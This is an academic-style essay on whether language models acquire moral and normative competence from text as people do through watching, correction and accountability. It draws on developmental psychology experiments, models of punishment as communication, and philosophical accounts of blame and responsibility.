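# Moral competence learned from text and from being held accountable by a community

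## What it means to learn a norm

A norm is a group's shared standard for what behaviour is acceptable, and breaking it tends to draw disapproval. Laws, table manners, queuing etiquette and the prohibition on hitting people are all norms. People learn most of their norms from one another, by watching what others do, being corrected and sometimes having to answer for something they did. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn norms first from an enormous body of written text and later from ratings, examples and further documents. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the two routes lead to the same ability.

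A care worker on her first day in a new home has read the handbook, which covers medication, lifting and confidentiality. It has nothing about the armchair by the window, which everyone treats as one resident's, or about when it is all right to change the television channel. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its tests of language models with a similar newcomer, who has to learn such expectations from corrections and disapproving looks.

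The handbook's rules are explicit norms, meaning that someone can state them precisely in words. Implicit norms guide behaviour even though nobody can state them precisely. The usual example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. An unwritten norm can still be explicit, as the rule about the television is, because any colleague could tell it to the new worker if she asked.

### Four achievements

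"She has learned the norm" could mean several things. It could mean that she can state it, for example by saying that residents have a right to privacy. But stating it doesn't help her much when a resident's daughter calls to ask whether her father has been crying again. To judge a case by the norm, she has to notice which facts bear on it, such as whether the father wants his daughter to know, and which don't.

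Most research on moral judgement in language models has not tested whether they notice the morally relevant features of a situation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers and found that the vast majority used prepared scenarios in which those features already stood out. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six leading models with professional philosophers and with people without philosophical training. On standard vignettes, the models generally did better than the untrained people. But when the researchers hid the relevant features among irrelevant detail, several models did significantly worse than humans at picking them out.

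A person can know a norm and fail to keep it. At the end of a double shift, the care worker may know that she should knock before entering a bedroom and still not knock. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008) summarises Sripada and Stich's account of human norm psychology, in which people have characteristic motives to comply with the norms they hold and to punish others who violate them. Stating a norm and judging by it require no such motives. Keeping a norm, in turn, does not require being able to state it, since most people keep the right distance in conversation but could not state the rule they are following.

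The last thing a newcomer has to learn is how to work out a norm that nobody has told her. If she sits down in the armchair by the window and the conversation stops, she can't learn why from the handbook or from general good sense. She has to notice that the silence is a reaction, connect it with the chair rather than with her accent or her late arrival, and sit somewhere else the next day.

### Sanction and accountability

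That silence is a sanction, which is any response that signals approval or disapproval of behaviour, from a frown or a smile to exclusion or punishment. Sanctions are often hard to interpret. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that people commonly enforce norms through silence, avoidance or the withdrawal of cooperation, none of which identifies the rule that was broken. Online moderators do much the same when they remove a post without explanation.

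Being accountable means that others have the standing to demand reasons for one's conduct, blame it and expect repair. A learner could receive many sanctions without being accountable to anyone. A dog scolded for climbing on the sofa has been sanctioned, but nobody expects it to explain itself. If the care worker moves the resident out of his chair, her supervisor may ask why she did it, reject the answer and expect her to apologise to the resident. Philosophers disagree about what gives people this standing, but the distinction between sanctions and accountability doesn't depend on the answer.

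### Moral competence and normative competence

In February 2026 Haas, Isaac, May and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on how to evaluate the ethics of language models. The paper rests on a distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason, and moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," May, a philosopher, told UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

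The distinction matters more for language models than for people because the models' training text includes the standard moral dilemmas and commentary on them. A model's good answer may therefore only imitate what good answers look like, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. They propose writing new questions and then varying the details. For example, a competent respondent would judge a lie to one's spouse more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but would not change the verdict because of the day of the week.

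In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ran a version of this test on nine frontier models, using three scenarios. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario that kept every morally relevant fact and number the same, and sampled each version a hundred times. Rewording alone changed how often a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points, and none of the nine behaved coherently across all three scenarios. However, the researchers picked dilemmas with two defensible answers. They also deliberately used no human baseline, so the study cannot show how consistent people would be on the same cases.

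Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the pessimism is overstated. They returned to a benchmark in which philosophers had written rubrics, lists of the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three frontier models had scored between 68% and 72% with open-ended answers. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write the rubrics instead, the models' lists captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. So the earlier scores partly reflected what the models were asked to do. It is less clear how much this shows about competence. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81%, which suggests that listing considerations is easy for almost any model. Listing them is also close to stating a norm, and Zhu and Lazar treat it as a different task from organising the considerations into a sound judgement.

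Some papers define "moral competence" differently from the *Nature* paper. Kilov and colleagues define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, without requiring that the agent act for the right reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a much stronger sense that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack it. This stronger sense comes close to making accountability part of the definition.

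Moral competence concerns acting on moral reasons, while normative competence concerns tracking what a group enforces. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust later behaviour. The care worker exercised it when she gave up the armchair. The theory behind it assumes no moral motives, only self-interested agents who avoid whatever the others predictably punish. Philosophers who write about responsibility also use the phrase, but for the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, which is closer to what is called moral competence here.

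Normative competence and moral competence can therefore lead people to act differently. Suppose the staff on a ward mock anyone who answers the call bell promptly. A newcomer with only normative competence will soon learn to be slow. One with moral competence will see that a resident needs help, and may keep answering promptly without understanding why her colleagues have stopped talking to her.

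### Moral rules and conventions

Psychologists draw a related distinction between moral and conventional rules. It goes back to Elliot Turiel, who in the 1970s set out to refute Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg's view that young children treat all rules alike, as things adults impose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his method. An experimenter tells a child about a transgression and asks whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, whether it would be wrong in another school or at another time, and why. Children typically say that hitting another child would be wrong anywhere, even if the teacher allowed it, because it hurts. They typically say that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only where there is a rule against it. Most children draw this contrast by their fourth birthday, and according to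 the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development*, three- and four-year-olds typically judge hitting to be wrong even if adults have permitted it.

The critics mostly accept these findings but dispute how far they extend. Richard Shweder and colleagues asked orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. Their American participants saw nothing wrong with it. The Indian participants judged it a serious transgression and gave the pattern of answers that Turiel attributed only to harmful acts. Turiel replied that the Indian participants did see harm, because they believed that fish would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite, with consequences that would offend her dead husband's spirit. Jonathan Haidt then devised cases meant to be harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it, and asked participants whether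 anyone was hurt. People in Recife, Brazil, were still more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral wrongs, and social class made a larger difference than city.

Shaun Nichols argued that strong feeling explains the pattern better than harm does. His participants thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own water glass before drinking from it, even if the hosts had said that anyone could. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment with an added question, and 71% of their participants said the spitting had a bad effect on the other guests, so harm could still explain the judgement. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked about adult wrongs such as whipping and slavery, and the answers departed sharply from the schoolyard pattern. Sackris goes furthest in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, doubting that moral judgement is a distinctive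 kind of judgement at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the cross-cultural question open. It seems safe to say only that children reason differently about hitting and about pyjamas.

Turiel thought a child can work out for herself that hitting is wrong by seeing the victim's pain and connecting it with her own. Nobody could work out a rule about pyjamas that way. If he was right, children learn conventions mostly through sanctions, but depend on sanctions much less to learn rules against harm. Nichols thinks people learn both kinds of rule mainly from others, and that emotion marks some of them as special.

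Several experiments that test whether language models can learn from sanctions use arbitrary norms, or "silly rules", which are enforced but have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. In one of Wynn and colleagues' communities, members replace the word "because" with the invented word "brimble". Using an invented rule is sensible because a model cannot pass by remembering it from training. But the "brimble" rule is a convention, and a model's success or failure at learning it does not show how well the model judges cruelty or fairness. Extending such results to norms about harm or justice requires further argument.

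### The two routes

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run it over a very large corpus and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. (Formally, they minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that piece.) Developers don't set out to teach norms at this stage, but knowledge of norms improves prediction. A model will better predict the continuation of "He came to school in his pyjamas and the whole class" if it has learned something about how school classes react. In post-training, developers train the model further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers,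 or on documents that describe how it should behave, and this shapes how it uses what it has learned. Zhu and Lazar recall that, until recently, many researchers expected moral understanding in a machine to require hand-coded moral theory or some equivalent of human moral learning. Pretraining and post-training turned out to be enough for at least some degree of moral reasoning.

People and language models learn norms in partly similar ways. People also read texts such as novels and handbooks, and the ratings used to train models look at least a little like correction. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) even models human beings as pretrained systems that complete patterns much as language models do. If that is even roughly right, the important difference lies less in the learning mechanism than in each learner's experience: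 whose behaviour it encounters, who reacts to it, and whether it faces consequences.

The question is whether learning norms from text produces systematically different competence from learning them in a community that holds the learner accountable. To show a difference, the errors would have to match what we would expect from each way of learning. A few mistakes by a chatbot would not be enough, since people make mistakes too. For example, a learner from text should be weakest on norms that people seldom write down, and better at stating norms than at interpreting someone's silence. The pattern would also have to hold when the tasks are reworded and appear in models from different developers, on tasks that people have done under the same conditions.

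Even then, the gap between people and models might be caused by something other than how they learned, such as a model's size or its lack of a body. The best evidence would come from changing what a model learns from, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the gap changes. If a larger model with the same kind of training closes the gap, the way it learned probably wasn't the cause. And even if people and models performed equally well on every such test, they might still give their answers for different reasons.

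## How people learn norms by watching and being corrected

A girl who sees her aunt take off her shoes at a neighbour's door may take off her own, and a week later she may tell her little brother off for keeping his on. Nobody has explained the rule to her or scolded her for breaking it. Cases like hers are hard for the simplest theory of how a community teaches norms to explain, which is that it punishes breaches until people stop. Developmental psychologists have studied such cases in the laboratory for nearly twenty years, mostly with three-year-olds and a hand puppet.

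### Inferring a rule from a demonstration

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught children an invented game. An experimenter used a small bat to push a block across a board into a gutter, and called this "daxing". She also lifted the board so that the block slid into the gutter, but acted as if that had been an accident. After the child took a turn, a puppet named Max said he was going to dax, and lifted the board. In the control version, the experimenter presented both actions as equally good and named neither, so Max broke no rule by lifting the board.

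The researchers tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. The three-year-olds often corrected Max when he got the game wrong, saying things like "It does not go like this!", but rarely when he made no mistake. The two-year-olds reacted similarly but less explicitly, mostly with commands like "Take the stick!"

The adult had helped these children a lot by naming the game and showing them what counted as a mistake. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, removed most of that help. Their 64 three-year-olds watched an adult do something with unfamiliar objects. The adult never said how anyone should use them, and nobody praised or scolded anyone. With half the children, he handled the objects as if he knew them well, while with the other half he looked puzzled and seemed to make up the action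 on the spot. Then Max came back and did something else with the same objects.

The children protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks if the adult had seemed to know what he was doing, and in 1.13 if he had seemed to be improvising. It made no difference whether the adult spoke to the child by name and made eye contact, or was a stranger busy at another table. The children apparently cared whether the action was something people already do, and judged this from the adult's confidence.

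When Schmidt and colleagues looked only at tasks in which a child had copied the action in full, children protested in 70% of them after a confident demonstration and in 42% after an improvised one. So the gap doesn't seem to arise just because children disliked seeing Max do something different from what they had done. They had more occasions to notice such a difference after a confident demonstration, because they had copied the confident adult more often.

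Even when the adult was improvising, 17 of 32 children protested at least once, which suggests that three-year-olds need very little evidence to infer a rule. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt, Butler and colleagues found that three-year-olds inferred a norm and enforced it on others even when the adult did nothing, in words or behaviour, to indicate that one existed. The paper calls them "promiscuous normativists". They will sometimes infer rules that don't exist, but a child who treats most adult habits as rules will probably offend fewer people than one who waits for proof.

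None of these children had seen anyone sanctioned for the action, so a child does not need a separate punishment, her own or anyone else's, for each norm she learns. However, a three-year-old has already been corrected about other things, and she may have learned from those corrections that a confident adult is usually doing something the way people do it. The experiments can't rule out that earlier sanctions taught her to look for norms.

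Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, showed cartoons to 11-month-olds. One character knocked two balls together, a second did the same, and the first greeted it happily. A third character then either copied them or did something different, such as throwing the balls in the air, and the pair either welcomed it or turned away angrily. The infants' pupils, which widen with surprise, widened more when the pair rejected a character that had copied them or welcomed one that hadn't (*p* = 0.019, with 29 infants).

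This is modest evidence. The researchers had also expected the infants to look longer at the surprising endings, but they didn't. Köster and Hepach acknowledge that the infants may have been thinking about who likes whom rather than about what one ought to do. Every cartoon also began with one character welcoming another that had copied it, so the experiment can show that infants connect conformity with approval, but not that they infer norms without seeing approval. Only the experiments with three-year-olds provide evidence of that.

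### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also copy actions that plainly achieve nothing, a tendency psychologists call over-imitation. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, an adult poked a stick into the top of a puzzle box before getting a reward out through a door lower down. When the box was transparent, so that the poking visibly had no effect, young chimpanzees skipped it, while three- and four-year-old children kept poking.

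The chimpanzees look cleverer here. The children may have misunderstood the box and thought the poking must do something. Or they may have taken the poking to be part of how one opens such a box, much as a guest at a formal dinner waits for the host to start eating without thinking the food would otherwise be inedible.

*Why Do Children Overimitate?* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2013) provides evidence for the second explanation, from an experiment that again used a puppet. Children protested when the puppet left out a useless step, and they did so more often when the adult had introduced the sequence as a named activity than when she had presented it as a way to get a result. Children who were only confused about the mechanism would have had less reason to protest more when the activity had a name.

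In *Rational Over-Imitation* (2016), Keupp and colleagues found that preschoolers copied fewer of an adult's useless steps when those steps used up materials. If copying were automatic, losing materials should have made no difference. If the children had believed the steps were needed to get the result, they should have been more willing to use up the materials. It seems more likely that they knew the steps were unnecessary and followed the adult's way of doing things as long as it didn't waste much.

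### What a sanction does to the learner

Watching is a poor way to find out what is forbidden. A child who has never seen anyone paint on the kitchen wall can't tell whether it is forbidden or people just don't want to do it. If she tries it and her father shouts, she learns something she could hardly have learned by watching him. But there are two different accounts of what the shout does.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), state both of them mathematically. On the reinforcement model, a sanction changes how much an action is worth to the learner. The value *Q* of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

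*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *f* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

where *f* is the feedback (positive for a reward, negative for a punishment), *s′* is the situation the action leads to, and the maximum is taken over the actions *a′* available there. The discount rate *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then does whatever has the highest value. On this model the girl stops painting the wall because painting it has become unpleasant.

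On the communication model, the learner treats the sanction as evidence about what the teacher wants. She considers possible target behaviours *π* and updates her belief in each one by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*π* | history) ∝ *P*(*π*) × *P*(*f*₁ | *s*₁, *a*₁, *π*) × *P*(*f*₂ | *s*₂, *a*₂, *π*) × …

The learner judges how likely each target behaviour is from how likely it seemed beforehand and how well it explains all the feedback so far. The girl now stops because she has worked out that her father doesn't want paint on the walls. She can apply this to crayons, and to days when he is out.

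The two models often predict the same behaviour, but an example from Ho and colleagues, a dog in a garden, shows how their predictions can differ. Suppose the dog is three steps from the back door and his owner wants him to come in. She gives him a biscuit for every step towards the door and nothing for a step away from it. Let a biscuit be worth 1 and *γ* be 0.9. If he walks straight in, he earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the lesson ends. If he keeps stepping forward and back, he earns 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 and so on, or about 5.26 in total. A dog who only wants biscuits will therefore pace back and forth and never come in, whereas a dog who takes each biscuit to mean "that was the right way" will know the whole route after three.

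An owner who thought of her dog as a reward-maximiser would soon notice the pacing. She would then give biscuits only for reaching the house, or punish each step back enough that the dog gained nothing by pacing. So we can tell which model people have in mind by checking whether their feedback leaves such loops.

Ho and colleagues asked adults recruited online to train cartoon dogs to follow a path into a house without walking on the garden. The participants saw single steps by different dogs and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats. Of the 39 people whose data the researchers used, 36 gave responses that would let a reward-seeking dog gain by repeating at least one loop of steps. When a loop included punishments, the researchers used each participant's own judgment of whether a dog would find the mixture worth having. In a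 repeat of the experiment, the results were similar whether the scale offered only physical treatment (36 of 40 people left such a loop) or only words (35 of 40).

Fifteen participants taught by rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones, as the communication model predicts. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. Neither model predicted this second pattern, but it resembles how people enforce many norms. "Keep off the flowerbeds", for example, forbids some places without specifying where to go instead.

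In later experiments, people taught a single dog that improved over time, and then computer programs that actually learned from their feedback. They still used rewards and punishments mainly as signals. This evidence is about teachers and doesn't establish how children learn. But if people mean their feedback as a message, a learner who treats it purely as a reward will sometimes learn the wrong thing. This also matters when developers turn people's ratings into rewards for a language model.

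Sarin, Ho, Martin and Cushman (2021), in *Punishment Is Organized Around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that participants expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a painful one. In some situations they preferred the harmless punishment. They also expected an offender to learn more when the point of the punishment was easy to work out. These findings are again about expectations of learning, but people punish one another every day, so it would be strange if their expectations were badly wrong.

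The pain of punishment can itself affect behavior. *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) describes economic games in which each player can pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Contributions fall quickly over repeated rounds, but they can stay high if players are able to pay to punish those who hold back. The free-riders presumably know what the others want from them, and a fine gives them a reason to do it. Material incentives can also backfire, as in experiments the paper cites where material rewards undermined young children's helping. So the communication model seems to better explain how people find out what a norm is, while the reinforcement model explains part of why they keep norms they would rather break.

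### Parents who explain

If a correction is partly a message, parents who explain it should achieve more than parents who only punish. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman argued for this from the 1960s onwards, though more because of empathy than information. He contrasted induction, in which a parent points out what the child did to someone else, with power assertion, which covers force, threats and the removal of privileges. A parent who says "He's crying because you took his lorry" directs the child's attention to the other boy. The child feels some of the boy's distress, sees that he caused it, and feels guilty. If the parent only smacks him, he thinks about the smack and how to avoid another.

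Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein's *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development* (1967) compared American seventh-graders, about twelve years old. In middle-class families, children whose mothers often used induction and seldom asserted power scored higher on measures such as guilt and readiness to confess. The researchers found few such relationships in poorer families, so induction may depend on circumstances that Hoffman's theory leaves out.

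It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because parents may reason more with children who listen. Choe, Olson and Sameroff (2013), in *The Interplay of Externalizing Problems and Physical and Inductive Discipline During Childhood*, followed 241 children from age three to ten and found signs of influence in both directions. Three-year-olds whom teachers rated as more disruptive and aggressive received more physical punishment at five and a half. But mothers who favoured reasoning when their children were three had less disruptive children at five and a half and reported less physical punishment.

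An older laboratory study came closer to isolating the effect of explaining a rule. In 1969 Ross Parke forbade young boys to touch some attractive toys and sounded a buzzer when they reached for one. Boys who also heard a reason for the ban resisted better once they were alone with the toys. The loudness and timing of the buzzer also mattered less when boys had heard a reason. We would expect this from the communication model, because without a reason a boy has to work out from the timing and the noise what he did wrong and how much it matters. However, leaving a toy alone for a few minutes doesn't show that a boy has a conscience.

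### Learning to share in two Congolese villages

American researchers did all of these studies of discipline with American families, and parents elsewhere may explain much less. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) covers two villages in the Republic of the Congo where BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers live side by side. The researchers asked 66 adults how they had learned to share with members of their own group. Of the 35 Bandongo, 22 described someone telling or advising them. Only four of the 31 BaYaka did, while 24 said they had watched or imitated others.

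One Bandongo woman recalled that her father once found her eating everything she had cooked. He told her she should give some to others, even if only a little, and she later concluded for herself that if she didn't share, nobody would share with her. A BaYaka man said he had watched how older children shared and then done the same with his friends.

Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest that the norms themselves may account for some of the difference. Among the BaYaka, anyone may ask for part of what someone else has, and the owner should give it. A child can learn this by watching, especially where households live close together and in view of one another. Bandongo sharing depends on kinship, status and who owes what to whom, which an onlooker can't easily see. If this is right, people explain a norm when its conditions are hard to observe.

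The researchers point out that the interviews have an important weakness, because people remember being told something more easily than they remember teasing or a cold reception. No BaYaka adult mentioned being sent to carry plates of food to other households as a child, although the researchers have seen children do this every evening. Earlier research among the Aka, another group of Central African foragers, found that adults taught practical skills through instruction and social norms through teasing and negative feedback.

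BaYaka adults rarely single out an individual for failing to share. They may blame a failed hunt on improper sharing, give a public speech against selfishness in general, or act out someone's selfish behaviour as satire. A child who has kept too much for herself has to recognise her own conduct in the performance. This takes much of the normative competence that Hadfield and colleagues describe, and a simple reward signal or a stated rule would not be enough for her to do it.

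The researchers also had 179 children and adults choose between keeping two sweets and giving one away, to find the age at which children's choices come to match adults'. They expected children to learn to share with their own group before the other group, but found no evidence of this. They conclude that children acquire both norms by middle childhood, but the game provides little support for this. Adults shared an estimated 36% to 45% of the time, and the estimated starting rate for the youngest children was 42%. With so little change to detect, the estimates of the age at which learning was complete were imprecise, averaging between 11 and 13 with margins running from about 5 to 20.

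### Correcting others

Children who have learned a norm also start enforcing it, fairly selectively. In a second experiment, Rakoczy and colleagues taught three-year-olds a daxing game played with building blocks. Max then used the blocks just to build. The children objected if he had said that he was going to dax, but mostly didn't if he had said that he wasn't playing and would rather build. He did the same thing in both cases, so the children were applying the rule only to those who had joined the game.

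Children readily copy adults, but they don't always copy an adult's choice of whom to punish. Kenward and Östh (2012), in *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, acted out stories in which one child doll attacked another without provocation and an adult doll then punished either the attacker or the victim. They asked 32 four-year-olds to help retell the story. When the adult doll had punished the victim, the children tended to change the story and punish or tell off the attacker.

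It is less clear why children enforce norms at all, since Max's mistakes didn't harm them and nobody rewarded them for speaking up. Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*, argues that humans evolved special motives for cooperating, including a sense of obligation towards a partner, resentment when a partner lets them down, guilt, and a wish to conform to the group's norms. His main evidence comes from comparisons with other great apes. In experiments where a pair has to work together for food, chimpanzees stop as soon as they have their own share, while young children carry on until their partner has hers. Children who break a commitment often apologise or try to repair the damage. Apes can't protest or apologise in words, but Tomasello adds that they also don't become especially upset when a partner stops cooperating. Jensen and colleagues likewise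 count the ability to learn and enforce norms among the abilities that make human cooperation unique.

### Whether people have a psychology made for norms

Sripada and Stich propose that people have two innate mechanisms for norms. One picks up cues that a norm exists and works out its content. The other stores the norm, detects breaches of it and motivates people to comply and to punish violators. On their account, people use these evolved mechanisms to learn the particular norms of their culture, such as whether cousins may marry.

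Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes that evolution supplied our norm psychology. She accepts that all human societies have norms, that norms matter enormously for cooperation, and that children behave normatively from an early age. But she thinks the innate part consists of general processes, such as reinforcement learning, that do many jobs in many species. In her account, each child also develops explicit ways of thinking about norms, building them from reasoning and an understanding of other minds through contact with the people around her. Heyes calls the result a "cognitive gadget". Reading is a useful comparison, since it is a specialised skill that most adults around us have, yet nobody supposes that there are genes for it.

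Heyes also objects to defining norms as rules in the head. We know what a written or spoken rule is, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a three-year-old to have a rule in her mind that isn't a sentence. Heyes would rather start with how people visibly comply, enforce and comment. A child who tells Max "It does not go like this!" is enforcing and commenting, and we can describe that without first deciding what is going on inside her.

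The puppet experiments have become central to this dispute because the children are so young and the demonstrations so brief. If a child knows more than her experience could have taught her, some of the knowledge must be innate. But by the age of three, children have heard many remarks about how people do and don't do things, so they have been learning norms long before their few minutes in the laboratory. On average, adults in the Congolese villages named about three people from whom they had learned to share within their group. This suggests that children have plenty to learn from, although an innate mechanism could use that experience just as well.

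Apes are harder for Heyes to account for, because general learning processes that many species share can't by themselves explain why only humans enforce norms as they do. She answers that humans inherit the explicit part culturally, and apes have no such culture to inherit. That would explain apes' lack of protest more easily than their lack of resentment. Tomasello's position also differs somewhat from the one she attacks because, as she notes, he thinks children construct much of their understanding as they develop. Heyes says she wants to make the rival claims testable rather than prove hers right. A useful test would compare children who hear very different amounts of talk about right and wrong ways of doing things. If Heyes is right, these children should differ in how they learn norms, as well as in which norms they learn.

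The answer also affects what to expect of language models. If general learning and the right social experience are enough to produce a norm psychology, a machine with similar experience might develop something like it. If it also requires motives that evolved only in humans, more experience would not make up for a machine's lack of those motives.

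## What being answerable to others adds

When the supervisor asks the care worker why she moved the resident out of his armchair, the worker could excuse herself by saying she didn't know the chair was his. She could justify the move by saying he was slipping out of the chair and might have fallen. Or she could admit that she wanted to clean under the window before lunch. The supervisor may then tell her that a clean floor is no reason to disturb a man who was comfortable, and send her to apologise and help him back into his chair.

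*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) counts this kind of discussion as part of accountability, along with the power to ask for information and to impose a sanction. A frown alone would have been a sanction without discussion, and the worker might have concluded from it that nobody may ever touch the chair. If the supervisor accepts that the worker was preventing a fall, the worker learns that the resident's safety matters more than his claim to the chair. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield, 2026) similarly argues that accountability can support blame and sanctions, but that its broader purpose is to promote learning, trust and better conduct in future.

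But a considerate colleague could have explained all this to her without anyone blaming her. So if accountability is essential to morality, as some philosophers think, it must do more than convey information.

### Resentment, claims and blame

In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", the British philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much when he was trying to help you as when he didn't care about you at all, but you will resent it only in the second case. Strawson thought that holding people responsible consists largely of such reactions. We resent ill will towards ourselves, feel grateful for goodwill, become indignant on behalf of others and feel guilty about our own conduct. "I didn't see your hand" works as an excuse because it shows there was no ill will.

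With a toddler, or someone in a psychotic episode, we tend to suspend resentment and think about how to manage or treat the person. Strawson called this taking the objective attitude. Parents of young children partly take this attitude and partly hold the child accountable. At first they treat her as if she could answer for what she did, and over the years this rehearsal gradually becomes real accountability.

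Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), asks what you could say to a man who is standing on your foot. You could get him to see that your pain is bad and that he can stop it, which is a reason anyone could give him. Or you could demand that he get off because it's your foot and he has no right to stand on it. That demand gives him a reason only if you have the authority to make it. Darwall argues that nobody can understand authority, claims or accountability without understanding the other two. If he is right, a learner could know all about how much it hurts people to have their feet stepped on and still not understand that she owes it to them not to do it.

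Victoria McGeer focuses more on how blame affects the person blamed. In "Civilizing Blame" (2013) and later papers, she describes resentment as the start of an exchange that invites an apology or an excuse, which in turn invites forgiveness. Someone who blames a boy for forgetting his sister treats him as able to remember her. He may not be very good at this yet, but he improves because people expect it of him. McGeer thinks adults also depend on one another's expectations to stay responsive to moral reasons.

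Blaming a boy for failing to do something he couldn't yet do looks unfair, even if it does him good. Darwall, following Strawson, insists that the usefulness of blaming someone is the wrong kind of reason to blame him. McGeer can reply that the ability was never fully inside the boy, because it consists partly in his sensitivity to what others will say. Her account also predicts that blame helps develop this ability. That is probably false for some kinds of blame, since a child whose parents humiliate him may mostly learn to hide things.

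In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith had described what such exchanges produce in an adult. Smith thought a person who grew up alone could no more judge his own conduct than the beauty of his own face, because he would lack the mirror that other people provide. Someone who lives among others learns in time to imagine how a fair and well-informed observer, the "impartial spectator", would see him, and can use that view to judge his conduct when he is alone.

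Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, in their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, model normative competence in machines on Smith's impartial spectator. They stress his point that a moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, even if nobody will ever blame her. But their list of what an AI agent would have to do consists of predicting how the community's institutions will classify an action, predicting the punishment, and adjusting to the risk. An agent could do all of this and still be indifferent to blame that it deserves but will never get. The three also ask for principled adherence to the community's rules, which they call normative compliance. Even so, Smith's spectator can side with one person against everyone around him, and it isn't obvious that an agent built to follow their list could do the same.

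### Whether anyone can do without it

The strong thesis is that nobody can become morally competent without being held to account by others. The weak thesis is that being held to account is the usual and best way to learn moral competence, though a learner might manage without it.

If moral competence includes responsibility to others by definition, the strong thesis is trivially true. On Haas and colleagues' definition, the thesis needs an argument. Darwall's is probably the best available, but it covers only part of morality. A woman doesn't seem to need to have been blamed in the past to see that a dog's collar is choking it and loosen the collar for that reason. She does need the idea that someone has a claim on her to understand what is wrong with breaking a promise, but she might have got that idea by making claims herself. For example, a girl whose brother snatches her toy car has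 some notion of a wrong before anyone accuses her of one.

The strong thesis is hard to test on people because practically every competent adult has been answering to others since early childhood. Children who grew up without this have usually also lacked affection, conversation and much else. Language models learn a great deal about morality from text before anyone reacts to anything they do, which separates some of these influences. A model that clearly met Haas and colleagues' standard without ever having had to answer for its conduct would refute the strong thesis as a claim about individual learners. Failure to meet the standard wouldn't confirm the thesis, because models also lack bodies, needs and a childhood.

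A defender of the strong thesis could reply that the people who wrote the text had been answering to one another all their lives, so the model's moral competence depends on their accountability. That may well be true, but it turns the thesis into a claim about communities, and that claim doesn't rule out learning morality by reading.

Philosophers who write about moral testimony have a different worry about reading. Alison Hills, in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that it's wrong, and Eleanor believes her without thinking about it further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which Hills treats as a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow an explanation of why an action is wrong, explain it in her own words,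 draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in similar cases. Hills thinks a friend can't give Eleanor these abilities just by telling her the conclusion.

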